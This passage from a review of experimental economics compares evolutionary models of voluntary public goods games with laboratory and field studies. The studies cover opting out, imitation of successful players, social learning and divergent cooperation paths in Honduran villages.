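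Cooperators were 0.3 percentage points more likely than free riders to join, but with a standard error of 6.6 points, the data are also compatible with a difference of more than ten points in either direction. Risk tolerance mattered more, with each additional point on a scale from 0 to 10 raising the chance of joining by about 6.6 percentage points. The payoff formulas of the voluntary game do not include risk attitudes.

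The experiment also compared two kinds of opting out:

| When players could opt out | Exit payoff | Players who joined | Average contribution | Contributed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | All | 22% | 43% |
| Before contributing | 61 | 86% | 22% | 50% |
| Before contributing | 70 | 50% | 22% | 53% |
| After seeing the partner's contribution | 61 | All, at first | 47% | 25% |

The drop in joining from 86 to 50 percent fits the models. A participant earns more than 61 points if the pair contributes over 5 percent of its tokens, but more than 70 only if it contributes over half. At the actual average contribution of 22 percent, a participant earned about 64 points. Half of the players still joined when they could have had 70 points by staying out.

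Contributions rose only when players could withdraw after seeing what their partner had done. Players who had contributed more than their partner withdrew in 80 percent of cases, which cancelled the game for both. At least one player withdrew in 76 percent of pairs, so most of the higher contributions produced nothing. Players can use this kind of exit to threaten free riders, but not in the (*c*, *p*) model, where they decide whether to join before anyone contributes.

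Opting out beforehand had no effect on contributions, but this is not evidence against the mechanism in the model. Groups of two cannot shrink.

A suitable way to test the models would be to invite the same people to play many times, with new partners each time, and ask how much they would contribute before asking whether they want to join. Researchers could then easily calculate the covariance of the two answers across people.

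### What people copy

The models assume that players compare payoffs, copy the strategies of better earners and occasionally explore other strategies. Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* with 400 students in groups of 16. In each of 25 rounds, every student played a prisoner's dilemma with four others, choosing one action for all four games. In 15 groups the students kept the same neighbours on a 4 × 4 lattice, and in ten groups the neighbours changed every round.

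At first, 62 percent of decisions matched the rule of copying whichever strategy did best in the neighbourhood. Choosing between the two actions at random would match the rule half the time, so this was not much better than chance. Traulsen and colleagues therefore simulated players who initially chose at random 76 percent of the time and otherwise copied the best strategy. The share of decisions that did not match the rule fell by about 4 percent per round, from 38 percent to about 15 percent by the end.

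Players also switched when there was nobody different to copy. Cooperators with four cooperating neighbours defected 28 percent of the time, and defectors with four defecting neighbours cooperated 25 percent of the time. The simulations of Sasaki and colleagues use an exploration probability of 0.001, or 0.1 percent. The students' rates are not fully comparable with this probability, since the students could only switch between two actions, and some may have had reasons for switching, such as expecting a neighbour to defect soon.

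This much switching removed the advantage of a lattice. Cooperation started at about 70 percent and declined similarly whether neighbours were fixed or changing, and no stable clusters of cooperators formed. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the same data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* and note that recent lattice experiments found much less cooperation than models predict. The thresholds derived for lattices may therefore be of little use for predicting the behaviour of people who switch this often.

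People also differ in what they want to know about others. In *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015) let 200 people pay to see the previous decisions or payoffs of their group members. Across three kinds of social interaction, 69 people consistently looked at what the others had chosen, and only 23 consistently looked at who had earned more, the behavior that standard imitation models assume.

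A month later, van den Berg and colleagues sorted 160 of these people into groups of five by what they had looked at, and the groups played a social dilemma for 20 rounds. Cooperation started at 36 percent among those who followed common behaviour and 35 percent among those who followed success. Over all rounds, the groups that followed success cooperated significantly less and earned less. A simulation with simplified versions of the two learning rules reproduced the difference.

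Experiments with graded contributions have found that information about successful people reduces cooperation. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2017), in *Social learning and the demise of costly cooperation in humans*, let players contribute between 0 and 20 units and varied what they learned about others. Social information never increased contributions, which were lowest when players could see how successful people behaved. Players preferred copying successful people, who had contributed less, to copying common behaviour. By the last round, the median contribution was below 3 units in every treatment with information, and it was zero in five of the eight treatments designed to test social learning. *Social learning strategies and cooperative behaviour* likewise found, in an online experiment, that contributions were more consistent with copying high earners than with copying prestigious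 people or the majority.

Contributions also decline when people learn only from their own results. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, compared explanations for the decline in 237 published public goods games. The best explanation was that people start out uncertain or mistaken about the game and learn from experience how to earn more. A falling average contribution in a compulsory game is therefore not evidence of imitation, although imitation also predicts it.

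It is harder to tell whether people copy the exact level of someone else's contribution. In Boun My and Chalvignac's compulsory groups, players who had contributed more than the others reduced their contribution 55 percent of the time, and players who had contributed less raised it 48 percent of the time. Copying could produce this pattern, but the limits on contributions could also explain some of it, because a player who contributes nothing can only move up and one who contributes everything can only move down. Burton-Chellew and colleagues found that low contributors tended to raise their contributions even among 288 players who knew nothing about their partners' choices.

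In experiments with two actions, players can only copy types. Experiments with graded contributions give good evidence that people learn from their own payoffs and move towards what successful people do. None of these experiments shows players copying a precise effort level, and none tests whether they copy how often someone else joins. The (*c*, *p*) model assumes that players copy both numbers exactly, which is convenient but not confirmed by these data.

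These studies also don't test how copying successful players affects contributions when people can leave. Semmann and colleagues displayed everyone's payoffs after each round, and more than 40 percent of participants were still contributing after 50 rounds. This suggests that seeing others' payoffs does less harm in an optional game, but their experiment differed from the others in too many ways to confirm this.

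### Two paths in Honduran villages

In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025) ran a compulsory game with 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages. Participants played ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of five and could contribute up to 12 lempiras per round, about a quarter of a typical day's income. Contributions soon separated into a high path and a low path, which rarely came together again. Groups were very likely to finish high if about 60 percent of their members contributed more than average in the first few rounds. Moves from the high path to the low one were more common than the reverse.

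Standard imitation cannot explain this, because with linear returns it should reduce contributions in every group, whatever level the group starts at. S-shaped returns can produce both a high and a low outcome, but the standard game has linear returns. The clusters that form around the balance point *Q* cannot explain it either, because they form only when players can stay out of the game.

A model without reciprocity can explain why some groups keep giving more than others, provided that players copy their groupmates regardless of payoffs. Papamichalis and colleagues estimate that when the other members of a group give one lempira more, a player gives almost one more in the next round. If five players give 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 lempiras, and each then gives the average of what the other four gave, they give 7, 6.5, 6, 5.5 and 5. The group's average is still 6, so under this rule groups that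 start at different averages keep them.

The rule does not explain why there are two paths, because groups that start in the middle would stay there. A tipping point requires players to respond more than proportionally, at least around the middle of the range. Conditional cooperation, in which people give more if they expect others to, could produce such a response, particularly when the same five people meet ten times. Papamichalis and colleagues interpret the delayed response as people updating their idea of what is normal.

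The models also omit social ties, which seem to have kept contributions high in the villages. People with more friends gave more and were less likely to drop from the high path to the low one, while household wealth did not reliably predict contributions. A model of strangers who copy each other based on payoffs is still a useful baseline.

### Fitting an evolutionary model to graded contributions

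The experiments above mostly test whether a model predicts the right direction of an effect. Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues (2026), in *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation*, show how to compare data with an evolutionary model in more detail. Voting on how to divide the pool was optional in their experiment, so the results don't apply to opting out of a project, but the same method would work there.

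The study began with simulations of players in groups of five, who could each contribute any whole number of units from 0 to 10. A strategy's chance of spreading depended on its payoff and on the strength of selection, which determines how much payoff differences matter. Under weak selection, contributions fell with each increase in the cost of voting, while under strong selection they often peaked at an intermediate cost.

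Salahshour and colleagues then ran a preregistered online experiment with 76 groups of five over 25 rounds. In the groups that could vote, contributions averaged 6.99 units when voting was free, 6.44 when it cost 1 unit and 5.12 when it cost 3. This decline matches the version of the model with weak selection. They judged the match by the overall pattern and used a separate behavioural model to describe individual decisions. Because they tested only three costs, they could have missed a peak in contributions at a cost between 0 and 1.

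A test of the voluntary game could likewise vary the return factor and the exit payoff. At the balance point, a higher return factor should lower effort and raise participation, while a higher exit payoff should raise effort and leave participation unchanged. If people instead simply give more when contributions are more productive, effort should rise with the return factor, so the experiment could tell the two explanations apart.
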